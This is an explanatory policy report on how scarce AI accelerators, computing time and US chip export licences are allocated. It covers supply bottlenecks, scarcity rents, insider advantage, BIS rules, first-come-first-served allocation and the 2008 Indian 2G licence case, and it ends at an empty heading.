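# Allocating scarce AI chips, computing time and chip export licences, and limiting insider advantage

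## Scarce chips, export licences and what it is worth to get one

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built for large volumes of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The most advanced accelerators, and computing time on large clusters of them, are called frontier compute. It is scarce in 2026 because buyers want more than factories can make, and the United States also restricts how many of the chips may go to certain countries. Chip makers therefore choose among customers, cloud companies choose among tenants, and a government office in Washington chooses among applicants for export licences, which are permissions to send a controlled item to a named foreign buyer. Being chosen by any of them can be worth millions of dollars, so people will work hard for it, sometimes by means that have little to do with how well they would use the chips.

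### Why chips are short

A finished accelerator needs a logic die (the part that calculates), high-bandwidth memory or HBM (stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough), and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. The scarcest of these limits output, so a company with dies for 100 accelerators, memory for 80 and packaging for 60 can finish only 60. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, does much of this work. It has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Almost all leading American accelerators also depend on TSMC's packaging process, known as CoWoS.

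Advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are all in short supply. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put demand for its 3-nanometre wafers at three times capacity. In July 2026, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". By October the company expected 2027 to be even tighter, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. SK hynix (2026), the South Korean firm that supplies HBM to Nvidia, expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Its managers told analysts that customers want more than twice the HBM it can now deliver, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

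Time is a bigger obstacle than money. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment this year, a budget it left unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full volume. Packaging can grow faster. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put CoWoS capacity at a little over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. If TSMC reaches that target, memory may well become the main bottleneck.

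A shortage of electricity or finished data centres can also make computing time scarce, even when there are enough chips. SK hynix's finance chief expects the big cloud companies to have secured more than twice as much power in 2027 as a year earlier. TSMC sent its own teams to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-centre sites, and concluded that demand would exceed its capacity even after allowing for delays there.

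These forecasts may not be reliable, since they come from sellers, who benefit when customers believe the shortage will last. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix calls its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that count includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Investors also have doubts. Even after a record quarter, the company's shares stood just over 50% below their mid-year peak, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The consultancy Gartner expects 80% of the specialist firms that run AI data centres to fail or be taken over in the coming years, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026). Wei discounts what his customers tell him they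 need: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." An official can safely assume a shortage when planning for 2027, but can only guess about 2030.

### Why an export needs a licence

Some of the scarcity comes from export controls rather than limited factory output. Advanced chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may export them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States has tightened these controls since 2018 to slow China's progress in advanced chips and the computing that depends on them. One of the main worries is China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology also serves the armed forces.

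BIS restricted exports of the leading accelerators in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed just under the limit because their chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. BIS closed that gap in 2023, partly by setting limits on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The controls also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment.

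The chance of getting a required licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case approval, they weigh each application and may grant it, reduce it, attach conditions or refuse it. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case approval for sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X, capped at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

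### Physical and legal scarcity

Physical scarcity means there are too few chips or computing hours. Legal scarcity means a cap or a refusal keeps a willing buyer from getting goods that exist or could exist.

The H200 shows how far the two can come apart. Late in 2025 Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 of them in stock. Its customers outside China had moved on to newer chips, and combined sales of the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Chinese buyers, meanwhile, had reportedly ordered more than two million. For the first 700,000 of those orders the missing ingredient was permission. (It can be missing on the buyer's side too. In March 2026 Nvidia paused H200 production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports.)

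Once the stock of H200s runs out, granting an export licence can make other customers wait longer for chips, because new H200s use the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200. IFP estimated that, if the supply of that memory cannot grow, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers. The January rule therefore requires applicants to certify that their exports will not reduce supply in the United States.

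The supplies of memory and export licences also respond differently to price. High memory prices lead SK hynix to build another factory, however slowly, but a high price for export licences doesn't increase their number unless officials change the rule.

Different people allocate supply at each stage. TSMC divides wafers and packaging among chip designers. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes Wei as saying that the company does not "play favorites among our customers". Chen's (2026) *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* reports, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple take the largest share of TSMC's advanced capacity. Both can be true, because a foundry that honours large, early bookings will give most to its largest customers without favouring anyone. For 2026, Nvidia booked more than half of TSMC's projected packaging output, while Google reportedly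 got less than it had asked for.

Nvidia, AMD and other designers then decide which customers receive finished accelerators. Cloud companies rent out computing hours on the accelerators they own, and public research computing centres award hours to scientists, usually after a committee has read their proposals. BIS, which owns no chips, allocates only the permission to export them, together with other government departments.

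### Scarcity rent

Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and earns $40,000 from it over its working life, after paying for electricity and other running costs. The $10,000 difference is a scarcity rent, the gap between what a chip or licence is worth to its holder and what the holder paid for it. If the company can buy these chips only with a licence, a free licence for 50,000 of them is worth 50,000 × $10,000, or $500 million.

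The figures are invented but plausible. At the end of 2025 the median on-demand price for renting an H200 was about $4.00 an hour, up from $3.20 a year earlier. A chip rented out every hour of the year at that rate would bring in about $35,000, though power, servers, buildings and idle time would reduce that considerably.

A real rent is harder to measure. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 a chip, when American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000. IFP estimated that this difference was worth roughly $3 billion to $7 billion across a stock of 950,000 chips. But large American customers negotiate private discounts, and some may pay less than $27,000, so an outsider who knows only list prices can badly misjudge the size of the rent and even whether it is positive or negative.

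The seller can also take some of the rent by raising its price. If the seller in the first example charges $38,000, it takes $8,000 of the $10,000 rent and leaves the buyer $2,000. The memory makers have done something like this, and SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC has held back. Wei said in July that he was jealous of such margins but would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. Some of those customers had reportedly offered double the regular price to secure supply. If the offers were serious, the rent on a wafer sold at the regular price was at least as large as the price itself.

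### Rent-seeking

People will spend money and effort to win a prize of $500 million. Economists call this rent-seeking when it aims to capture a scarcity rent without producing anything. The term comes from Anne Krueger, whose *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) dealt with import licences in India and Turkey.

Krueger argued that restricting imports with a fixed number of licences does more harm than a tariff that cuts imports by the same amount. Textbooks of the time treated the damage as equal. Under a tariff, the treasury collects the gap between the domestic price and the world price, whereas free licences give it to whoever holds them, so people use up real resources competing for licences. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they did not need, even while existing plant stood idle. Where officials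 allocated them in proportion to applications, too many firms entered the import trade. A bribe itself only transfers money, but if officials collect bribes, people will spend years and pay fees competing to become officials.

She put the rents she could identify in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income, and those from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15% of national product. The waste is as large as these rents only if competitors spend the rents' full value trying to win them, which depends on how many can compete. In a simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on trying. Ten firms competing for a $500 million licence would then spend $45 million each, or $450 million together. Two firms would spend $125 million each, or $250 million together, which is still half the licence's value. Few companies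 can sell accelerators at the level of the H200, so export licensing is probably closer to the two-firm case.

### Insider advantage

An insider advantage is a gain in an allocation that comes from private information or private access to the people deciding, rather than from a better claim or a higher offer. It is narrower than lobbying, which is open to anyone with a budget. A company that wins chips because it already has a powered building ready for them is not an insider in this sense. The 14 customers whose long-term contracts with SK hynix include deposits are not insiders either.

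The advantage takes three forms.

1. Knowing the date or the rule early. A firm that learns on Monday that applications open on Friday can have its papers ready when rivals first read the notice. Early warning also helps people whom a rule is meant to stop. The Congressional Research Service noted that the slow process of drafting controls may signal to Chinese firms that restrictions are coming, which gives them time to stockpile.

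2. Knowing or influencing the price. Take the licence for 50,000 chips again, and suppose the government sells it by sealed bids with a secret reserve price, the lowest it will accept, of $5,000 a chip. A bidder who would otherwise have offered $9,000, and who learns both the reserve and that nobody else is bidding, can offer $5,000 and save $200 million. Influence works earlier, while officials are still deciding what to charge.

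3. Having access to the person who decides. A private meeting lets an applicant find out what worries the official and answer it, while a rival sends the same form to the same office and hears nothing. No money has to change hands for this to alter the result.

Access is the hardest of these to police because officials need to talk to industry. Only the companies have the order books and prices needed to judge whether a shipment would lengthen American waiting times.

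### Four rules and five aims

There are four basic ways to divide a fixed quantity among too many applicants.

- First come, first served gives the chips or licences to qualified applicants in the order in which they apply, until none are left. It needs no judgement about merit, but it pays people to be early.
- A lottery draws the winners at random from everyone who qualifies. Nobody can improve the odds of a single entry by effort or connections, though people may try to enter many times.
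- An auction gives the quantity to those who offer the most money. Much of the scarcity rent then goes to the seller, provided that enough bidders compete.
- Case-by-case approval leaves the choice to officials, who weigh each application against stated criteria. It is the only one of the four that can take account of facts particular to one buyer, and it also gives the most room for private access.

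The choice among them depends on the purpose of the allocation, and the usual aims conflict. They are value in use (chips should go where they do the most good), revenue for the public, security, fairness among applicants, and speed. Willingness to pay is a decent guide to value in use among companies, but a poor one between a company and a university laboratory, which may have the better project and a hundredth of the budget. Security checks take time, and chips lose value in the meantime, as the collapse in H200 sales after newer chips arrived shows. A government that wants revenue has a reason to approve sales that its own security staff would refuse. Security also conflicts with fairness, because officials who refuse an application based on secret intelligence often cannot tell the applicant why, and outsiders then cannot tell a sound refusal from a favour to a competitor.

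## Deciding how many chips may be allocated, and in what unit

Before officials can divide chips or licences by any rule, they need to set a total, the unit it is counted in, and the period it covers. They should publish all three before the first application arrives, because applicants will otherwise try to negotiate them.

Suppose ten companies each ask to export 20,000 chips, and the licensing office has announced a total of 100,000. Any chip one company gets is then unavailable to the others, and a company that gets 5,000 can add up the awards and ask why a rival got 20,000. If the office instead promises only to approve "reasonable quantities", a well-connected applicant can get its full 20,000 and no rival can show that it lost anything, because the official can reply that he would have turned the rival down anyway. A fixed total also gives applicants a reason to argue for a larger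 one, and they will do that in private meetings if they can get them.

A fixed total may be badly wrong from the start, and a new chip or a security scare can make even a sensible one unsuitable within a year. Officials can limit the damage by announcing in advance when they will review the total and on what grounds they may change it.

### What to count

A cap on the number of chips pushes every buyer towards the most powerful one. US rules mostly count total processing performance (TPP) instead. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the official definition of TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do in a second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and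 the bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 does about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

A cap set in TPP allows fewer chips as chips improve. IFP's figures imply that a B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, or a TPP of roughly 36,000. A cap that allows 50,000 H100s would therefore allow about 22,000 B200s.

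TPP ignores memory, however. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models, so a buyer under a TPP cap would usually prefer it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), therefore allows case-by-case approval only for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

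### Country caps in the AI Diffusion rule

The most ambitious attempt to set totals in advance was the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS published in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It allowed almost unlimited exports to 18 allied countries and kept a presumption of denial for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country, including both India and Iceland, got the same allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the rule's text as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

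Dividing 790 million by 15,800 gives 50,000 chips, the figure that the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also used. A government that gave the United States satisfactory security assurances could get up to twice as much. The allowance capped the total chips accumulated from the start of 2025, so a country that used it all in the first year would have had none left for the next two. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a three-year plan would make the limits predictable for industry. It set no figures beyond 2027, because security needs and the industry were changing.

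Several kinds of purchase did not count towards the country cap.

| Allowance under the rule | TPP | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
| One vetted national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
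| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A national operator was a data-centre company, usually from outside the allied countries, that had passed BIS's security vetting. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS set these companies' allowances to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Vetted companies from the United States and its allies could instead put up to 7% of their computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25% in all such countries together. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 7% is the equivalent of 70,000, more than the standard cap for a whole country.

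So the 50,000-chip cap was a poor guide to how many chips a country might end up with. A country with two national operators at their full 2027 allowance could have had 690,000. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the exemption was meant to give foreign firms a reason to adopt American AI standards. The cap served mainly to limit unvetted buyers and push the larger ones into vetting.

The rule's text sets no order in which applications drew on the cap. BIS was to review applications under a presumption of approval until the TPP it had licensed reached the cap, and then under a policy of denial. Filing dates did not affect the count. Suppose a country had room for 10,000 more chips, one company applied for 8,000 in March and another applied for 8,000 in April. If officials approved the April application first, only 2,000 chips would remain for the March applicant. An official could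 change the result by delaying an application, without refusing anyone. Ranking applications by filing date would have removed that discretion but encouraged a race to file.

To guard against inflated requests, BIS required a purchase order with each application, and the licence would generally cover no more than the quantity ordered. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so it committed the buyer to very little. And because the limit applied to chips licensed, an unused licence would apparently still have counted towards it.

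The best feature of the scheme was a public dashboard where BIS listed each country's allowance and the TPP it had licensed so far. Applicants could have checked how much room was left without knowing anyone in Washington. BIS last updated the page on 15 January 2025, two days after publishing the rule. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal repeal came only with a new rule on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The caps never constrained anyone, so there is no evidence on whether BIS would have held to them when a friendly government asked for more.

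### Half of American sales

For each product, the January 2026 rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half of American shipments, measured in TPP. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Because both totals are for the same chip, counting chips gives the same answer as counting TPP.

If a chip has had 600,000 American sales since launch, the limit for China is half that, or 300,000. An exporter that has already shipped 200,000 there can ship 100,000 more, so an application for 150,000 is 50,000 too large. Another 100,000 American sales would raise the limit by 50,000, enough to cover the full application.

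The ratio usefully sets a limit of zero for a version made only for China, as the H800 was, because it would have no American sales. But it also lets the seller influence its own limit. Every two chips sold in the United States allow one to be sold in China, so a company with a good margin on Chinese sales could afford to discount its American ones. And because the count includes American sales since launch, the limit stays high long after American buyers have lost interest in the product.

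Outsiders can only estimate the total, because neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes sufficiently detailed sales figures. IFP started from 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025, assumed that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States, and halved the result to get roughly 787,500. The same method gave 29,600 for AMD's MI325X, for a total of about 817,000 chips. To allow for higher sales or a higher American share, IFP put the upper limit at around one million. That is about 183,000 more chips than its estimate, worth about $5 billion at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each. One million H200s would be 20 times the standard allowance that the Diffusion rule had given to countries such as Singapore and Israel.

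The actual limit may be far lower, because the exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that they will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for use in the United States.

In the example above, suppose 60,000 of the chips are unsold in a warehouse and the seller would have to make the other 40,000. If factories are full, making them will probably displace production for an American customer, so a strict official would allow only 60,000. A lenient official might accept that the factory would have found the capacity anyway and allow all 100,000. Both officials apply the same 50% limit, but they can disagree about 40,000 chips because the certificates are vague.

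IFP's main criticism is that the rule gives no method for deciding whether an export takes chips away from American customers. BIS promises to check the certificates routinely "using any methods it deems appropriate". Using public information, IFP found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock of H200s would deprive American buyers of chips, but strong evidence that making new ones would. By that standard, much of the theoretical one million should not go to China.

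Even an honest exporter may be unable to answer the question. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it doesn't know what TSMC would do with the capacity if Nvidia gave it up. IFP suggests that BIS put that question to TSMC and the memory makers, and ask the exporter for its stock, its current American orders, its prices in the US and China, and its delivery times over the previous 24 months. These are sensible questions to ask every applicant, but the answers would still leave a good deal to judgement, since IFP counts a sale as diversion if even one American customer would have bought a chip at the Chinese price. The wording is also very broad, covering phone processors and gaming chips as well as accelerators, so a delayed order for gaming cards could in principle block an export of H200s.

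BIS could leave less room for bargaining by publishing a running total, as it had planned to do for the country caps. The January rule does not provide for one, although BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia recently said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the limit matters little to the company for now.

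### Size thresholds and the withdrawn worldwide draft

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered a system with no overall total. Its draft would have required American permission for virtually all accelerator exports, as Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. Larger purchases would have faced stricter conditions. An analysis from Fudan University describes a lowest tier for purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent in computing power. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, according to Republic World (2026). For 200,000 or more, the department considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

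Thresholds let buyers know which conditions to expect, but they do not limit how many chips leave the country. They also give buyers a reason to split their orders. A company that wants 3,000 chips can have four subsidiaries order 750 each, unless officials count the whole group as one buyer. The Diffusion rule did this for its small licence-free purchases by treating the ultimate parent company as the recipient.

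The largest purchases would have involved open-ended bargaining. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent licences for the United Arab Emirates required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, and estimates that such terms would double the cost of the hardware for buyers elsewhere. That estimate seems too high, since the investor would own whatever it paid for in the United States. But a buyer with good access can negotiate better terms on how much it must invest and what counts as investment.

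Freifeld (2026) reported that the department sent the draft to other agencies for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told her the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. An American official said the rule had only ever been a draft.

The rule that BIS issued in November is narrower and contains no country caps. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres that share work count together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting capacity between sites. The rule also adds licence requirements for some exports to Brazil,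 the United Arab Emirates and several countries in South-East Asia. As in the withdrawn draft, the threshold determines who must apply, but not how much BIS will approve.

### American buyers first

Congress has considered limiting exports to chips that American customers do not want. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before sellers could send them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Nvidia had also lobbied against it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the bill and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States.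 Huang replied that he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details.

American demand is hard to measure, which makes a priority rule less precise than it looks. If a company can make a million chips and has American orders for 950,000, it may export 50,000. But customers who fear a shortage order more than they need, and 50,000 speculative orders would stop exports altogether, even if the customers later cancelled them. Demand also depends on price. A seller that wanted to export more could raise its American price until enough customers stopped buying, so the rule would need to set the price at which Americans get first refusal. The supply certificates in the January rule already give American buyers a similar priority, with the same difficulty, but BIS can remove them by changing its rule, while an Act of Congress would be harder to undo.

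Banks's bill has not returned in that form, but a different one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is close to becoming law. It would require a licence to export chips above one power level and ban exports to countries of concern above a higher one, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). It would also let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in this year's defence package, which both chambers must still pass. BIS would still have to decide how many chips between the two levels to license.

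## First come, first served

Once officials have fixed a total, the simplest way to divide it is first come, first served. The office has to do little more than date each application and check that the applicant qualifies, so the rule is cheap and quick to run. It also looks neutral, because a company that misses out can see from the dates that it applied too late.

First come, first served works well when there is enough for nearly everyone, or when applications are spread out because people's needs arise at different times. It works badly when an office offers something for much less than it is worth and many people are waiting for it. Knowing the opening time is then the main advantage.

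Suppose an office will license 100,000 chips in two lots of 50,000, to the first two qualified companies that file. If the scarcity rent is $10,000 a chip, each lot is worth $500 million. If ten companies are equally ready and all hear of the opening at the same time, each has a one-in-five chance of getting a lot, which is worth $100 million on average. A company that learns the time a day early is almost certain to get a lot, so the tip is worth about $400 million to it, and an official could give it in one phone call. If the office charged $9,000 a chip for the licence, the rent would fall to $1,000 a chip and the tip would be worth about $40 million.

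### Paying with time

Even when nobody has a tip, the rent tends to go to waste. In *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, the economist Yoram Barzel (1974) treated waiting time as something buyers give up in addition to money. If a good is too cheap, people arrive earlier and earlier until the wait deters enough of them. Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) describe standing in such a queue as a way of working for the good.

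Suppose a shop gives away 100 tickets, each worth $100, and thousands of people who value their time at $20 an hour want one. Anyone who expects to wait less than five hours will join the line, so it forms about five hours before the shop opens. The 100 winners wait a total of 500 hours, worth $10,000 to them, for tickets worth $10,000. If the shop had charged $100 a ticket, it would have received the $10,000, whereas the time spent queuing benefits nobody.

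People who value their time less gain more from a queue. If 40 of those in line value an hour at $10, the five-hour wait costs each of them $50, leaving $50 of the $100 benefit. That can be a reason to favour queues for subsidised food, but it is a poor reason to use them for chips, because the applicants with time to spare are large companies that already employ export lawyers.

Racing for a free good can use up its value, just as waiting for it can. In the Oklahoma land rushes, settlers raced to claim free plots from a fixed starting time. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) tested a version of Barzel's theory on more than 73,000 claims and found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier. They infer that investment in speed, which did nothing to improve the land, used up the potential rents. Some settlers, known as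 "sooners", entered before the start and hid until they could claim.

Companies can file an online application in minutes, so they have little need to queue. Instead, they spend money on preparing their paperwork in advance and finding out when applications open.

### India's 2G licences

The best-documented case of first-come, first-served allocation going wrong is from India. In 2008 the Department of Telecommunications awarded 122 licences to run telephone networks, which made the holders eligible for second-generation (2G) mobile spectrum. The two fullest accounts are Justice Singhvi's Supreme Court judgment in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India* (2012) and *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010), a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor.

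A nationwide licence cost Rs 1,658 crore, or about $420 million at the time (a crore is ten million). Bidders had set that price in 2001, when India had fewer than four telephones per 100 people, compared with 18 by 2007. In August 2007 the telecoms regulator admitted that the old fee was no longer realistic, but it advised keeping it for 2G spectrum so that newcomers would face the same charges as their competitors. It also hoped that cheap entry would help spread mobile service to the countryside.

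Others in the government objected. The finance ministry's top official asked how a price set in 2001 could apply in 2007 without even being adjusted. On 2 November the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, asked the telecoms minister, A. Raja, to consider an auction and a higher fee. Raja replied within hours that an auction would be unfair to new companies, since existing operators had got their spectrum without one.

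In 2003 an earlier minister had decided that companies could apply for licences at any time and would get spectrum if some was available. He noted on the file that this would in effect favour whoever came first, but hardly anyone had chosen first come, first served as a way to divide scarce spectrum. While applications came in one at a time, the department had little need to define "first". It was supposed to process each application within 30 days, but according to the CAG, in 2004–05 it delayed 14 of 15 by between 608 and 969 days.

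By 24 September 2007 the department had 167 applications. That day it announced that it would accept no more after 1 October. An official had proposed 10 October, but Raja chose the earlier date. The regulator had recommended against limiting the number of licences, but companies could guess from the deadline that spectrum was about to run out. Another 408 applications arrived in eight days, 267 of them on the last day, bringing the total to 575.

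On 2 November Raja decided that the department would process only applications received by 25 September, the day newspapers reported the deadline. This left 232 applications. The department did not publish the new cutoff until 10 January 2008.

It later told the auditor that there was too little spectrum for everyone, and that the fairest way to divide the applicants was by whether they had applied before or after the news. This is partly reasonable, because a deadline does attract speculators. But by November officials could see exactly which applicants a given cut-off date would include, so they were in effect choosing the winners when they chose the date. Singhvi pointed out that the new date helped some property companies with no telecoms experience, which had applied only on 24 September.

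### 10 January 2008

At 2.45 pm on 10 January, the department asked applicants to come to its headquarters in New Delhi by 3.30 to collect its replies. It had found 121 of the 232 applications eligible, and for each of these it handed out a letter of intent, which promised a licence if the company met conditions such as paying the entry fee and providing bank guarantees. The department had previously sent such letters by post and allowed 15 days to meet the conditions. This time companies met them for 78 of the letters on the same day and for the other 43 the next day.

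They hurried because the department had changed how it decided who was first. Until then, a company's place in the queue had depended on the day its application reached the department's registry, and it kept that place if it met the conditions within the 15 days. On 7 January Raja approved a change, which the department announced on the 10th, so that the first company to meet the conditions would get the first licence. A sentence in the draft announcement ranked companies that complied on the same day by their application dates. Raja struck it out as "not necessary as it is a new stipulation", though the CAG remarked that the new test of who was first was also a new stipulation.

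The change let some recent applicants overtake companies that had waited much longer.

| Service area | Company | Applied | Received spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | Spice | August 2006 | not by March 2010 |
| Delhi | Swan | March 2007 | August 2008 |
| Maharashtra | Idea | June 2006 | May 2009 |
| Maharashtra | Spice | August 2006 | May 2009 |
| Maharashtra | Unitech | September 2007 | September 2008 |

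Thirteen applicants had brought bank drafts dated before the announcement. The auditor concluded that someone had told them in advance, and Singhvi found that officials had stage-managed the day for companies that knew of the change. The licensees answered that newspapers had already reported that licences might come in January. The drafts alone do not prove a tip-off, since a careful company that read the papers would also have had its money ready. However, no company could have learned from the application rules that an hour's head start would decide its rank.

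The department had not checked the applicants carefully either. The CAG judged that 85 of the 122 licences went to companies that did not meet the department's eligibility conditions. Six new companies received spectrum in 81 service areas between April 2008 and January 2009, but by the end of 2009 none had started service on the required terms in any of those areas.

### Resales and the estimates of loss

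Some of the new licensees soon brought in foreign partners at high prices. Swan had paid Rs 1,537 crore for licences in 13 of the 22 service areas. It transferred about 45% of its shares to Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates for more than Rs 3,544 crore according to the judgment, or Rs 3,217 crore according to the auditor. Unitech, a property group, had paid about Rs 1,650 crore for licences covering the whole country. Norway's Telenor paid Rs 6,120 crore for a majority of Unitech's telecoms business (60% according to the judgment, 67.25% according to the auditor). Japan's NTT Docomo paid even more, Rs 12,924 crore, for 27% of Tata Teleservices, but that sale is weaker evidence of what a licence was worth because Tata was already an established operator.

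The CAG used four prices to estimate how much the government had lost. The first came from S Tel, a company that lost applications because of the changed cut-off. In December 2007 S Tel offered Rs 13,752 crore over ten years for spectrum across the country, and the CAG discounted this to a present value of Rs 8,825 crore. The second and third were the values that the Unitech and Swan deals implied for a nationwide licence, and the fourth was the price of third-generation (3G) spectrum in a 2010 auction.

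| Price used | Value of a nationwide licence (Rs crore) | Loss on the 122 licences (Rs crore) | Total estimated loss (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan share sale | 7,758 | 33,230 | 57,666 |
| S Tel's offer | 8,825 | 38,950 | 67,364 |
| Unitech share sale | 9,100 | 40,442 | 69,626 |
| 3G auction | 16,750 | 102,498 | 176,645 |

To estimate the loss on the 122 licences, the auditor valued the spectrum at each of these prices and subtracted the Rs 9,014 crore the government had received. S Tel's discounted offer, for example, was about 5.3 times the official fee, so the licences were valued at Rs 47,964 crore and the loss at Rs 38,950 crore. The totals in the last column also cover 35 approvals for existing operators to use a second mobile technology, and extra spectrum that some operators held beyond their contracts.

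The highest total, about $40 billion, became the headline figure and is the hardest to defend. It values 2G licences granted in 2008 at a 2010 price for 3G spectrum, which was more useful for data. The auditor replied that 2G networks had by then improved so much that the regulator was recommending 3G prices for some 2G spectrum. S Tel's offer is weak evidence because the company attached conditions to it, never had to put down the money, and later withdrew it.

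The auditor probably misread the share sales, though they look like more solid evidence. If Telenor paid Rs 6,120 crore for 67.25% of Unitech's telecoms company, the whole company was worth Rs 9,100 crore, or 5.5 times the entry fee. But the judgment describes the deal as an issue of new shares, so Telenor's money went into the company. If all of it did, the Rs 9,100 crore included Rs 6,120 crore of new cash, and everything else the company had, including its licences, was worth Rs 2,980 crore, or 1.8 times the entry fee. By the auditor's method, the loss on the 122 licences would then be about Rs 7,200 crore instead of Rs 40,442 crore.

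The CAG called all four estimates "presumptive" and concluded that the loss was undeniable but that the amount "could be debated". Kapil Sibal, who followed Raja as telecoms minister, said there had been "no loss", The Hindu reported. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which prosecuted the case, later alleged a loss of Rs 30,984 crore. The licences were almost certainly under-priced, given the rush for them and what foreign companies paid to enter the market, but nobody knows by how much.

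### Cancellation, auction and acquittal

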